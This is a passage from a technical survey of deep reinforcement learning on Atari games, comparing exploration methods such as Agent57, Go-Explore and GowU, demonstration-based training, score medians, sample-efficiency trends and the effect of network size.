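Never Give Up also learns 32 policies in one network, each with its own bonus weight β between 0 and 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained only on game points but can learn from what the policies with larger weights find. The agent averaged about 10,400 points in Montezuma's Revenge after some 35 billion frames, while a version of its base agent without the bonus averaged about 2,300. In Pitfall! it averaged 8,400, the first positive average by an agent without demonstrations or hand-made features. But the bonus didn't raise scores in Solaris or Venture, so Taïga and colleagues' objection still partly holds.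 The method also needs a lot of play. Hou and colleagues' own version scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge when they ran it for 50 million steps.

Never Give Up gives all 32 policies an equal share of play, even in games where seeking novelty wastes time. Agent57 adds a controller that picks one policy at the start of each episode and records the game score at the end. It favours policies with high recent scores but also gives some preference to those it has rarely tried, much as the UCT planner does with moves. It discards old results because the best policy early in training may not be the best one later. The controller can therefore settle on policies with little or no novelty bonus in an easy game, while in a hard one it can use policies with larger bonuses until they find rewards and then switch.

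The controller also chooses how far ahead the agent looks, because each policy has its own discount factor, up to 0.9999. Agent57 has a second change that makes learning more stable. It estimates game points and bonuses with separate networks and adds the results:

Q = Q(points) + β × Q(bonuses)

Agent57 was the first learning agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games, though it took almost 80 billion frames to do so on the last one. Its success with one set of settings is a good answer to the complaint that bonuses help on a few games and hurt on others. The result is weaker evidence for the bonus itself, because Agent57 averaged 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge, slightly less than Never Give Up, and several of its improvements have little to do with novelty. For example, its higher discount factor should help with the late penalties in Skiing, because at 0.9999 a penalty half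 a minute away keeps 96% of its value.

More recent work has also tried to make agents explore without any bonus. Nishimori and colleagues train an agent to maximize its best result over several tries. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, their agent outperformed a version of PPO that gets extra reward for varied actions. On Craftax, a larger open-ended game, it roughly matched a tuned version of that PPO agent. Neither test includes Montezuma's Revenge, where a bonus has made the most difference.

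## What did demonstrations and returning to saved states add?

An agent with a novelty bonus must still get through the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in every game before it can learn about the later ones. From 2016 on, several teams avoided much of that repetition by using recordings of people playing or by restoring the emulator to positions that a search had already reached. Average scores rose from about 10,000 points to 58,000 with videos and, by 2026, to 196,000 with restored positions. These agents had help that DQN did not, so it is debatable whether their scores belong in the same list as DQN's.

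### Starting from positions a person reached

The simplest method mainly changes where DQN's training games begin. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* used 100 positions saved from a person's play in Montezuma's Revenge and another 100 from Private Eye. Each training episode began from one of these positions, chosen at random, and lasted at most 30 seconds. If a reward is close by, DQN's random moves can find it, and the network can then learn to reach it from a little further away.

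After 50 million frames, the agent averaged 379 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 177 for random play. In Private Eye it averaged 1,264, compared with −41. The test games also began from positions taken from human play, using a separate set of 100, so the 379 isn't comparable with a score from the opening screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to fetch the first key but not to avoid monsters. Most of the saved positions in that game had no reward nearby, so the agent probably learned little from many of its training games.

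Putting human play directly into the replay memory helped even less. The team recorded about 5.5 hours of play and drew half of every training batch from the recording. This agent averaged 218 points, though it trained for only 15 million frames.

### Rewards from a YouTube video

Saved positions have to come from someone playing in the researchers' own emulator. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary videos instead. The videos differ from the emulator's screen in size and colour and don't record which buttons the player pressed.

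The team first trained a network to turn each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that the same situation gives similar numbers in different videos. The network learned from two tasks that need no human labels. In one, it predicts how far apart in time two frames from the same video are. In the other, it matches a frame with a snippet of the soundtrack. Atari games make distinctive sounds when the player jumps or picks something up, and the soundtrack task made the network respond more strongly to items such as keys.

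The team then took one more video and placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame, or roughly once a second. The agent earns a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen is similar enough to one of the next two checkpoints. An agent that follows the video therefore earns a reward about once a second, and random moves only have to cover the short distance to the next checkpoint. The agent always starts from the beginning of the game and never needs to return to a saved state.

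| Game | Average human | Video reward only | Video reward and game points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

Without the video, the same agent scored nothing in Pitfall! or Montezuma's Revenge. When the team compared raw pixels instead of the network's numbers, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye but made no progress in the other two games, so those two required the learned comparison.

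The scores are averages over 200 episodes, but they are for the best policy in each game. The tests also used no-op starts, so the agent could have relied on exact timing more than is apparent from the scores.

### Working backwards from the end

Salimans and Chen also used a single recorded game, but they restored positions from it in reverse order. Training starts near the end of the recording, and the agent plays on from there. When at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the human player's score for that stretch, the starting point moves back a little. This continues until the agent plays the whole game from the opening screen.

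The five-stage illustration of the route to the first key shows why this helps. If an untrained agent passes each stage with probability 0.1, it needs 100,000 episodes on average to reach the key from the start, because the five probabilities multiply. An agent that begins just before the last stage needs about 10. If it practises until it passes that stage almost every time and then begins one stage earlier, it again needs about 10 episodes for its first success, because only the new stage is difficult. Repeating this for all five stages takes about 50 episodes, plus the practice needed to master each stage.

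Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent must choose the right one of two actions N times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Random play needs around 2^N steps to find the reward. With the moving start, the agent has N choices to learn and needs on the order of N steps for each, so the total grows as N². For N = 20, that is a few hundred steps instead of about a million. Training time in their experiments grew in line with these formulas.

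For Montezuma's Revenge, the two researchers recorded a game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. The trained agent's 74,500-point route, mentioned earlier, took about 12 minutes. The agent scored higher by collecting more diamonds, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which neither of them had known about.

But the agent coped badly with randomness. With sticky actions its average score fell to about 10,000, and with 1% of its decisions replaced by random ones it fell to 8,400. No-op starts did little harm, and in most games the agent still matched the recording's score. This is a good reason to doubt that no-op starts are a hard enough test for any agent trained on a single route.

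Salimans and Chen found that they had to move the starting point backwards gradually to get any benefit from the recording, which may explain why starting from random human positions had helped DQN so little. Their method failed on Gravitar and Pitfall!, where they couldn't find settings that worked all the way back to the start. The run on Montezuma's Revenge took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they couldn't measure how consistently the method succeeds.

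### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and four colleagues developed at Uber, produces its own demonstrations. Stanley and Clune announced the first results in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (2018), and full papers followed in 2019 and 2021.

Go-Explore addresses a weakness of novelty bonuses called *detachment*. Suppose an agent finds two new corridors and explores part of the first. The bonus there shrinks, and the agent moves on to the second. By the time it has finished, its policy may no longer lead back to the first. Go-Explore avoids this by keeping a permanent record of the places it has found, called the *archive*.

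The archive divides the game into *cells*, which are groups of similar screens. In the version without domain knowledge, the program shrinks each screen to a tiny, coarse grey image, and screens that look the same at that size share a cell. The version with domain knowledge defines a cell by facts the researchers chose, such as the room, Joe's position in it and the keys he holds. Joe at the foot of a ladder is then in the same cell wherever the skull is. For each cell, the archive stores the best route found so far and a saved emulator state.

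The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it by restoring its saved state.
3. Explore from there with random actions for a fixed number of steps.
4. Add every new cell to the archive, and update a known cell if the new route to it is better.

The choice in the first step is random, with probabilities proportional to a score for each cell. Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, gives the formula as

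score(c) = M(c) × [ Σₐ ( wₐ / (vₐ + ε₁)^pₐ + ε₂ ) + Σₙ wₙ(1 − hₙ) + 1 ].

The first sum runs over three counts vₐ: how often the search has chosen the cell, how often it has reached the cell, and how often it has chosen the cell since doing so last led to anything new. The weights wₐ and powers pₐ are settings, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small constants. For example, with a weight of 1 and a power of ½, a cell chosen 4 times gets about 0.5 from the first count, and one chosen 100 times gets about 0.1. The second sum adds wₙ for each neighbouring cell that isn't in the archive yet (hₙ is 1 if the neighbour is in the archive and 0 if not), so cells at the edge of the explored area score higher. The final 1 gives every cell some chance of being chosen. M(c) depends on the game level and equals 1 outside Montezuma's Revenge.

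Returning to saved states shortens the search from the start of the game, much as Salimans and Chen's method shortens it from the end. Once the search has passed the first ladder, it can resume from there instead of passing it again. But because it has no recording to follow, it also makes many attempts from cells that lead nowhere.

The search yields a list of actions that works only if the game behaves identically every time. So in a second phase, Go-Explore uses its best routes as demonstrations to train a neural network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, this time with sticky actions. The trained network plays from the opening screen without restoring saved states.

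Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, nearly four times the 11,347 that Stanley and Clune give as the best earlier average. That comparison excludes agents that used demonstrations, such as the video agent, which had already reached 58,175 under easier rules. With domain knowledge, the 2019 paper reports an average above 650,000 and a best game of almost 18 million. In Pitfall!, it reports an average of almost 60,000 with domain knowledge, while the 2021 version without it averaged 6,945, just above the average human. How cells were defined therefore mattered far more than most changes of algorithm.

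### Two successors from 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, replace the archive of cells with a population of games running in parallel, a method they call Go-With-Uncertainty, or GowU. In Montezuma's Revenge, it runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. In each round, every copy picks an action at random and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps. If the player in one copy loses a life, that copy restarts from the position of the group's winner, the surviving copy with the most points. Points are rare, so ties are common, and GowU breaks them in favor of the copy on the least familiar screen, as measured by the prediction error from random network distillation. If every copy in a group has lost a life, they all go back one to three rounds. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's position.

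A simplified example shows how copying the survivors can help. A correct path is D steps long, and at each step a random move has an even chance of leaving it for a trap. Inside a trap, two-thirds of moves lead to a dead end. A single random player completes the path with probability 2^−D, which is about one in a million for D = 20. Now take a large population, with a share x on the correct path. At the next step half of that share stays on the path, while the other half enters a trap but survives for now. Of the players already in traps, a third survive. After survivors replace the dead, the expected share on the path is

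x′ = (x/2) / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x).

The share x starts at 1, falls to 1/2, 3/8 and 9/28, and approaches 1/4 without dropping below it. About a quarter of the population stays on the right path however long it is, so the population needed grows only slowly with D.

The example assumes that wrong turns are fatal, but in Montezuma's Revenge a player can also wander safely in a room that leads nowhere. This is presumably why the measure of unfamiliarity matters so much. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose at random among the survivors, the search never finished the first level.

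Like Go-Explore, GowU then trains a policy backwards from the routes it found, using ten routes per run. The table gives average scores. The human averages are those Burda and colleagues used, and the Go-Explore scores are for the 2021 version without domain knowledge.

| Game | Average human | Go-Explore, trained policy | GowU, search | GowU, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
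| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 6,945 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The search results come from 100 runs per game and the policy results from ten, each repeated with five seeds. Even the worst of the ten policy runs in Montezuma's Revenge averaged 130,501, so the lead over Go-Explore isn't due to luck. Mhammedi and Cohan also claim that GowU explores about ten times as efficiently as agents with novelty bonuses. This claim applies only to the search, which used 400 million frames in Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million in each of the other two games. Training the policy took another 15 to 20 billion frames, about as many as the largest experiment with random network distillation.

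GowU uses sticky actions in both phases and needs no hand-made cells, but it restores emulator states, and its search receives a signal when the player loses a life. In Pitfall! it also treats any loss of points as a death and keeps resetting the game's 20-minute clock by writing to the console's memory. The clock runs normally during policy training and tests. Mhammedi and Cohan describe the method as free of domain-specific knowledge, which slightly overstates the case, though these rules provide much less game knowledge than a list of rooms and keys would.

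The search also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that Mhammedi and Cohan believe nobody had documented. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If Joe jumps left from the rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, he loses the key and gains points without opening a door. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so he can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. A search that always favours the highest score would therefore never leave the level. To prevent this, the team wrote a detector that checks for the room and the jump whenever Joe gains points, and GowU treats a match as a death.

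A second loop lets the player collect 1,000 points again and again in a treasure room, so the team discards any test game with 30 or more such rewards in a row. The team does allow some of the best policies to move back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key reappears, which can be faster than fetching keys from distant rooms. It seems fair to count those points, since this is how the game normally works. But a higher score may then come as much from collecting the first key repeatedly as from playing better in the later rooms.

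Carlson's TopoExplore makes a much smaller change to Go-Explore. It looks for holes in the explored area, which are unentered places surrounded by cells in the archive, and raises the scores of those cells. Larger holes get a larger bonus. A cell's share of the bonus shrinks each time the search tries to enter the hole from it, and the method gives up on a hole after too many failures, since it might be solid wall.

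On 189 artificial worlds, many of them with enclosed chambers, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. Enclosed areas like these are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, where the search visited every room around an unentered one in only 7 of 100 runs. When it did, TopoExplore's bonus directed 33% to 45% of the choices to the surrounding rooms. In five of the six cases involving one particular room, the search entered it sooner than the same run without the bonus. Scores didn't improve, with a median of 27,500 over 50 runs against 30,000 for Go-Explore, a difference well within chance.

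A version that also favours cells near doors and cells reached with a key had a median score of 36,000, compared with 31,400 for Go-Explore, over 200 runs. Carlson attributes most of that gain to the doors and keys, and he didn't test Go-Explore with the same information. All of these scores are for the best route found in 60 million frames, using restored states, a deterministic game and hand-made cells. They show how well the search works, but they aren't comparable with the scores of trained policies.

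### The dispute over comparability

The table shows how much the help and the test rules vary, using each method's average score in Montezuma's Revenge.

| Method | Help during training | Test rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checkpoint replay | 100 human positions, restored states | Human starts | 379 |
| Aytar and colleagues | Four videos | No-op starts | 58,175 |
| Salimans and Chen | One recorded game, restored states | Sticky actions | about 10,000 |
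| Go-Explore, no domain knowledge | Restored states, deterministic search | Sticky actions | 43,791 |
| GowU | Restored states, loss-of-life signal, bug detector | Sticky actions | 196,312 |

Restoring saved states is the most contested kind of help. After a mistake, an agent with a novelty bonus has to cross the early rooms again, while a search with saved states can return directly to where it was. The planners of 2012 could also restore states and still scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, so restoring states isn't enough without a good rule for choosing where to return.

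The human checkpoint replay paper expects critics to call its saved positions a "deus ex-machina". It replies that they only provide extra starting points and don't explain the game to the agent, but concedes that the person used common sense to reach them. Salimans and Chen acknowledge that imitation methods generally need less control over the game than their own method does.

Mhammedi and Cohan defend restored states on practical grounds. A physical robot can't return to an earlier state, but much of today's training takes place in simulators, which can, and the final policy doesn't need the ability. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the final policy can play, because that policy starts from the opening screen and sees only images. It doesn't show that the same method could find the route in an environment that can't restore earlier states.

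The 2021 Go-Explore paper tests a version in which the agent returns to a chosen cell by playing its way there with a learned policy instead of restoring a saved state. Sticky actions apply throughout training. The agent averaged about 20,000 points in Pitfall! and 98,000 in Montezuma's Revenge. It still had the help of hand-made cells, but the result is strong evidence that returning before exploring works without restored states.

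Aytar and colleagues tried restarting their agent from positions along its own route and found that this helped very little. Their agent already received a reward every second or so, which suggests that restoring states matters mainly when the next reward is far away.

A deterministic search also raises the problem of memorised moves that the Brute exposed. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that tests should include randomness but training doesn't have to, because a developer with a simulator can switch it off. This is reasonable for Go-Explore because its second phase uses sticky actions. An agent that skips such a phase can lose much of its score, as Salimans and Chen's did when it dropped from 74,500 to about 10,000.

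GowU avoids the objection by using sticky actions during the search as well, but returning to saved positions makes this test easier. If a delayed action happens to carry Joe safely past the skull, GowU saves the position and doesn't have to get past the skull again until it trains the policy. An agent that had to play its way back would need to get past the skull reliably, whatever the delays.

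## How do scores grow with frames, computation and network size, and do all games gain alike?

Between 2015 and 2019, the best median human-normalised score on Atari rose from 79% to about 2,000%. The largest training runs also grew from 200 million frames per game to tens of billions, and the extra frames seem to account for roughly half of the rise. Gains varied widely across games. Within 200 million frames, a good agent gets close to the best possible scores on Boxing and Skiing, but it makes little progress on Pitfall! in that time.

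### The median from DQN to MEME

The table lists medians over the usual 57 games. The first four come from *Rainbow*, where DQN's median is lower than the 93.5% given earlier partly because it covers eight more games. The Ape-X score is the one Brundage (2018) used to check his predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the medians for R2D2 and Agent57, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives those for MuZero and the paper's own agent, MEME. Most of the frame counts and training times come from *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021). All rows except the last are for games without sticky actions.

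| Agent | What was new | Frames per game | Hardware and training time | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | Q-learning with a deep network | 200 million | one graphics processor, 9.5 days | 79% |
| Double DQN, 2015 | separates choosing the next action from valuing it | 200 million | one graphics processor, about a week | 117% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay, 2015 | repeats surprising steps more often | 200 million | one graphics processor | 140% |
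| Rainbow, 2017 | combines six improvements to DQN | 200 million | one graphics processor | 223% |
| Ape-X, 2018 | many copies of the game feed one learner | 22.8 billion | one graphics processor and hundreds of processor cores, 5 days | 434% |
| R2D2, 2018 | adds a network with memory | 37.5 billion | as for Ape-X, 5 days | 1,936% |
| MuZero, 2019 | plans ahead with a learned model of the game | 20 billion | tens of TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), 12 hours | 2,041% |
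| Agent57, 2020 | adjusts its novelty bonus and discount factor to the game | 90 billion | one graphics processor and 256 copies of the game | 1,933% |
| MEME, 2022 | learns more from each frame | 1 billion | five TPUs, about 21 hours | 1,185% |
| MEME, sticky actions | same agent | 1 billion | same | 1,074% |

Rainbow combines Double DQN and prioritised replay with four other parts. A *dueling* network estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action adds. The training targets sum several real rewards before adding an estimate of the rest. The network predicts how likely each possible total reward is, instead of only the average, and it explores by adding noise to its weights.

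Some of these medians are less reliable than they look. R2D2's median comes from a later run by the Agent57 team (Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues), but its frames and training time come from the original run. For MuZero, the Agent57 paper reports a median of 2,382%, about 340 points above the figure in the table, though both describe the same 2019 agent. The paper also reports each agent's best average during training, which favours agents whose scores fluctuate.

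The series is harder to continue after 2022 because researchers have mostly turned to other questions. *Beyond the Rainbow* (Clark and colleagues, 2024) aimed for good scores on a desktop computer. Its agent trains on 200 million frames in about 12 hours and reaches an interquartile mean (IQM) of about 740% on 60 games. The IQM is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme games can't distort it. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions an agent, LBC, with a mean above 10,000%, but a few games with enormous scores can produce such a mean.

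*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports a median score of 409% over 56 games for a new method, with three runs per game. In the same comparison, DQN has a median of 177% and R2D2 has 132%. R2D2's median in the Agent57 paper is nearly 15 times as high. The training run in the 2025 comparison was probably much shorter, since R2D2 was designed for billions of frames. A median is therefore hard to interpret without the number of training frames.

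The hardest games are still difficult for agents that learn from a single copy of the game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues chose because progress on them had been slow. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, its median score is 69% of human level. Wayfarer learns *options*, skills that last many steps, such as crossing a room, and can choose one as a single decision. The options come from the slowest-changing features of what the agent controls on the screen, so it can learn them without scoring any points. In Private Eye, one option led all the way to a gun that an agent choosing one move at a time needs about 600 correct decisions to reach.

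### More play or better algorithms?

Ape-X's median score is nearly twice Rainbow's, but Ape-X trained on 114 times as many frames. Marc Bellemare, one of the creators of the ALE, told Brundage that Ape-X had the best results available but that comparing it with earlier agents was not a very good measure of technical progress. He said "it's more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers", though he added that there was a case for getting such methods to work on large distributed systems. Among agents with resources similar to those of 2016, the best median Brundage could find was Rainbow's 223%.

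Bellemare's point is right about that comparison, but it explains less of what happened next. R2D2's original run used 1.6 times as many frames as Ape-X, and its median was about 4.5 times as high. MuZero used slightly fewer frames than Ape-X and had a median nearly five times as high. (It also used much more powerful hardware, so this doesn't show that the algorithm alone was responsible.)

Extra play also helps little if an agent can't learn from it. Fedus and colleagues' Rainbow agent, for example, gained very little when they doubled its training. Dorner doubts that billions of frames would have helped DQN at all, given the shape of its learning curve. At DQN's original speed, 20 billion frames would also have taken about two and a half years, so Ape-X and its successors had to generate frames faster before they could benefit from that much play.

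Dorner draws two trends to separate the two sources of progress. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million frames. Over two years, the unlimited trend rises fourfold and the limited one about twofold, so on a logarithmic scale about half of the progress remains when the number of frames is fixed. That half includes gains from larger networks and from training more often on the same frames, as well as from better algorithms. Dorner warns that both slopes are uncertain because each rests on only a few record scores.

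Results from just after Dorner's study fit the slower trend fairly well. MuZero had a median of 731% after 200 million frames in 2019, and a 2021 version reached 1,006% with the same budget. Muesli, a DeepMind agent from 2021 that also learns a model of the game, reached 1,077%. DQN's median was 79% six years earlier, so the median doubled about every 19 months.

### Learning more from each frame

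The number of frames measures how much an agent has played, but agents vary a lot in how much they train on each frame. The training rates in the Agent57 and MEME papers allow an estimate of how many times each agent trained on a step before discarding it.

Agent57 trained on each step it collected about 0.8 times on average, compared with eight times for DQN and about 12 for MEME. Agent57 ran 256 copies of the game at about 260 steps a second each, producing about 66,560 new steps a second. Its learner made about five updates a second, each on 64 sequences of 160 steps, so it trained on about 51,200 steps a second. MEME collected about 13,000 frames a second, or roughly 3,240 steps, and trained on about 38,900 stored steps in the same time.

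This helps to explain why Agent57 was so slow at easy games. After a billion frames it averaged 62 points in Breakout, where DQN had averaged 401 after a fifth as many. In Pong it was still losing heavily, with an average of −15. By Kapturowski and colleagues' scores, it was above the human average in only 18 of the 57 games at that stage. (DQN had beaten its human tester in 23 of 49, though the human scores weren't all the same.)

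More training on old data can also make an agent unstable, and much of MEME's design is meant to prevent that. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of its network, so new information reaches them slowly. MEME uses the latest network instead. To keep training stable, it ignores an example if the new estimate is already far from the older copy's estimate and training on the example would push it further away. When Kapturowski and colleagues removed this safeguard and went back to targets from the older copy, performance fell more than with any other change they tested.

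MEME also trains all 16 of its policies on every piece of experience, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it. If a policy trained to seek novelty finds a reward, the policy trained only to maximize the score can learn from it at once.

The extra training takes computing time. If each of Agent57's steps covers four frames, as is usual, its 90 billion frames took about four days. MEME took about 21 hours for its billion frames. It used 90 times fewer frames but finished only about four times sooner, on different hardware. Kapturowski and colleagues found diminishing returns from repetition. Using each stored sequence six times instead of three helped a lot. Going from six to ten helped only modestly, in games such as H.E.R.O. and Montezuma's Revenge, and gave much worse results for the time spent.

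### Frames needed to reach human level

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that Agent57 passed the human average in 51 games within 5 billion frames. The other six games, which included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, took longer, and the last of them, Skiing, took 78 billion frames.

Skiing was slow for a different reason from the exploration games. Agent57 needs a very high discount factor to account for the game's late penalties, but this makes the totals it learns from vary a lot, so it takes more games to tell good decisions from bad ones. The human score in Skiing is also unusually good, at −4,337. This is close to the best possible score of −3,272, while random play scores −17,098. An agent has to ski nearly perfectly to pass the human score, whereas in Breakout it needs only 30.5 points out of a possible 864.

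MEME passed the human average in all 57 games within 390 million frames. The "200x" in its paper's title compares the frames MEME and Agent57 each needed in their slowest game, which was a different game for each agent. MEME was 721 times faster than Agent57 in Skiing, so it must have needed only about 108 million frames there. After 200 million frames, it was still below human level in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. The speed-up was 35 times in the median game and only nine times in Road Runner.

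Two details make the result a little less impressive. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris, some of which had held Agent57 back. With sticky actions, MEME took 505 million frames to pass all 57 games, and its pass on Pitfall! is doubtful. Its average there after a billion frames was 7,821, above the human score of 6,464, but the standard deviation over five runs was 16,816. Numbers like these would result if one run did very well and the other four scored almost nothing.

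### Which games level off and which start late

The table shows scores from Kapturowski and colleagues for nine games, without sticky actions.

| Game | Average human | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 12.1 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 62.1 | 696.9 | 747.6 | 831.1 |
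| Pong | 14.6 | −15.0 | 20.3 | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −25,261 | −4,289 | −3,402 | −3,273 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 | 51,870 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 980 | 507,776 | 136,692 | 526,240 |
| H.E.R.O. | 30,826 | 8,851 | 102,146 | 33,872 | 199,881 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 200 | 8,666 | 2,863 | 12,437 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 274 | 13,655 | 574 | 46,735 |

Scores in Boxing level off because a player can't score more than 100, and Pong stops at 21. Scores in Double Dunk, Tennis and Surround also change very little between 200 million and a billion frames. In these games, an agent that has reached the maximum score can improve only by reaching it faster. A version of R2D2 averages exactly 999,999 points in Seaquest with no variation between runs, which suggests that the score counter has run out of digits.

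Scores in other games keep rising. Between 200 million and a billion frames, MEME's raw score more than doubled in 13 of the 57 games. The largest increase was about 80-fold, in Pitfall!, though results varied widely between runs. Montezuma's Revenge rose more than fourfold. Scores also rose late in Frostbite and H.E.R.O., although at 200 million frames Frostbite was already well above human level and H.E.R.O. slightly above it, so late rises aren't limited to games where the agent can't find its first reward.

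In ten games, MEME's average score was lower after a billion frames than after 200 million. Most of the drops were small or within the variation between runs, but the drop in Beam Rider, from 68,535 to 51,870, was large compared with that variation. Agent57 scored 283,845 in Beam Rider, so MEME was still far below the highest possible score.

The median doesn't show much of this variation between games. MuZero's median human-normalized score is above 2,000%, yet it scores 0 points in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, 0.4 points in Venture, and less than random play in Skiing and Solaris. If MuZero reached exactly human level in all six games where it is now below it, its median wouldn't change, because those games would still be in the lower half.

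To show how agents do on their weakest games, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues use a *capped mean*, which counts any score above 100% as 100%. Agent57's capped mean is 100% and MuZero's is 90%, although MuZero has the higher median. A version of R2D2 that can adjust its discount factor has a median of 2,358%, also higher than Agent57's, but it falls short of human level in three games.

Even the size of an improvement can depend on which average is used. In the same runs of the Wayfarer experiments, the agent with learned options did 2.51 times as well as the agent without them by the median, 1.44 times by the IQM and 1.21 times by the mean. With only ten games, the median depends on the two middle scores, so a large gain in one of them can move it a lot.

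### How fast has sample efficiency improved?

Dorner defines an agent's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of frames it needs to reach a given score. If DQN needs 200 million frames to reach a certain median score and a later agent needs 50 million, the later agent is four times as efficient. Comparing frames at a fixed score avoids the problem that twice as many points in a game need not mean playing twice as well.

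Dorner read the frames off published learning curves and treated each paper as a measurement of the best efficiency at its date, even if it set no record. Periods without progress therefore lower the estimated rate. A line fitted to the logarithms gives the doubling time, which depends on the target:

| Target score | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| DQN's median | 11 months |
| Double DQN's median | 10 months |
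| Dueling network's median | 15 months |
| Median of C51, the 2017 agent that predicts a range of totals | 18 months |

If sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, the frames needed to match DQN would fall from 200 million to about 21 million in three years. The doubling times for stronger targets are longer, but they are estimated from data covering shorter periods, so they don't show that progress slows at higher scores.

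Progress wasn't smooth. Dorner found little improvement in 2016, then rapid gains once researchers started to predict the whole range of possible total rewards. In early 2021, the most efficient agent on the full 57 games still dated from 2018. Dorner had no learning curves for MuZero, however, and its strong score at 200 million frames suggests that progress may have been faster than he estimated. Published curves are also an uneven sample, since researchers tune their agents for different goals.

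A separate test limits agents to 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames. That is a little under two hours of play, about as long as the human testers had to practise. The test's 26 games are listed with their reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). They include Private Eye and Freeway but not Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Gravitar or Venture. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games that are easy to explore, and they doubt that some of the other games can be learned from scratch in so little time.

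Some early gains on this test came from retuning an existing agent. Dorner notes that two of the best results with very few frames in 2019 used essentially Rainbow with different settings. Rainbow's designers had tuned it for 200 million frames, and it did much better with far fewer frames once it was retuned for that.

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, was a larger step. Like MuZero, it learns a model of the game and plans with it. It also learns to predict compressed versions of later screens, which gives it more training signal from each frame. It reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%. DQN needed 500 times as many frames for roughly similar results. A 500-fold gain in frame efficiency is about nine doublings in less than seven years, which would be slightly faster than Dorner's trend, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the 26 games are easier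 to explore than the full set.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), by Schwarzer and colleagues in 2023, reached an IQM of about 105% on the same test without planning. It is closer to DQN than EfficientZero is, because it learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. BBF uses a much larger network than DQN and makes several changes that let such a network learn from so few frames, including periodically resetting some of its weights.

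### Do larger networks help?

The networks in Atari agents stayed small for many years. Simply enlarging a network like DQN's often helped little. For instance, when Fedus and colleagues doubled the capacity of Rainbow's network, performance improved modestly at best.

One likely reason is that a Q-learning agent's targets and data both change as it learns, whereas the labels in ordinary image recognition stay the same throughout training. A network that has closely fitted early, mistaken targets may be slow to fit better ones later. This would also explain why resets help a large network such as BBF's.

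Larger networks may also need a different design. MEME's network is much deeper than DQN's, but Kapturowski and colleagues found that several common *normalisation layers*, which keep the signals inside deep networks at a steady size, made their agent worse. They controlled signal size through the weights instead. MEME also changed many other things, so we can't tell from its scores how much the depth contributed.

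Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested size more directly in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024). They replaced one large layer in DQN and Rainbow with a *mixture of experts*, a set of smaller networks that share the work. Performance on 20 games improved as they added experts, when they used a version that blends the experts' outputs. Enlarging the ordinary layer to a similar number of weights didn't bring the same benefit, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

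The largest network among these results, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), learned by imitating expert agents instead of from rewards. It has 1.18 billion weights, hundreds of times as many as DQN's, and DeepMind trained it on 51 Atari games. This single network played all of them and beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, the experts themselves scored below the human average. This shows that one large network can learn to play dozens of games without the severe interference that Fedus and colleagues found within single games. It is weaker evidence about whether a larger network would discover those skills itself, because the experts had already done the exploring.

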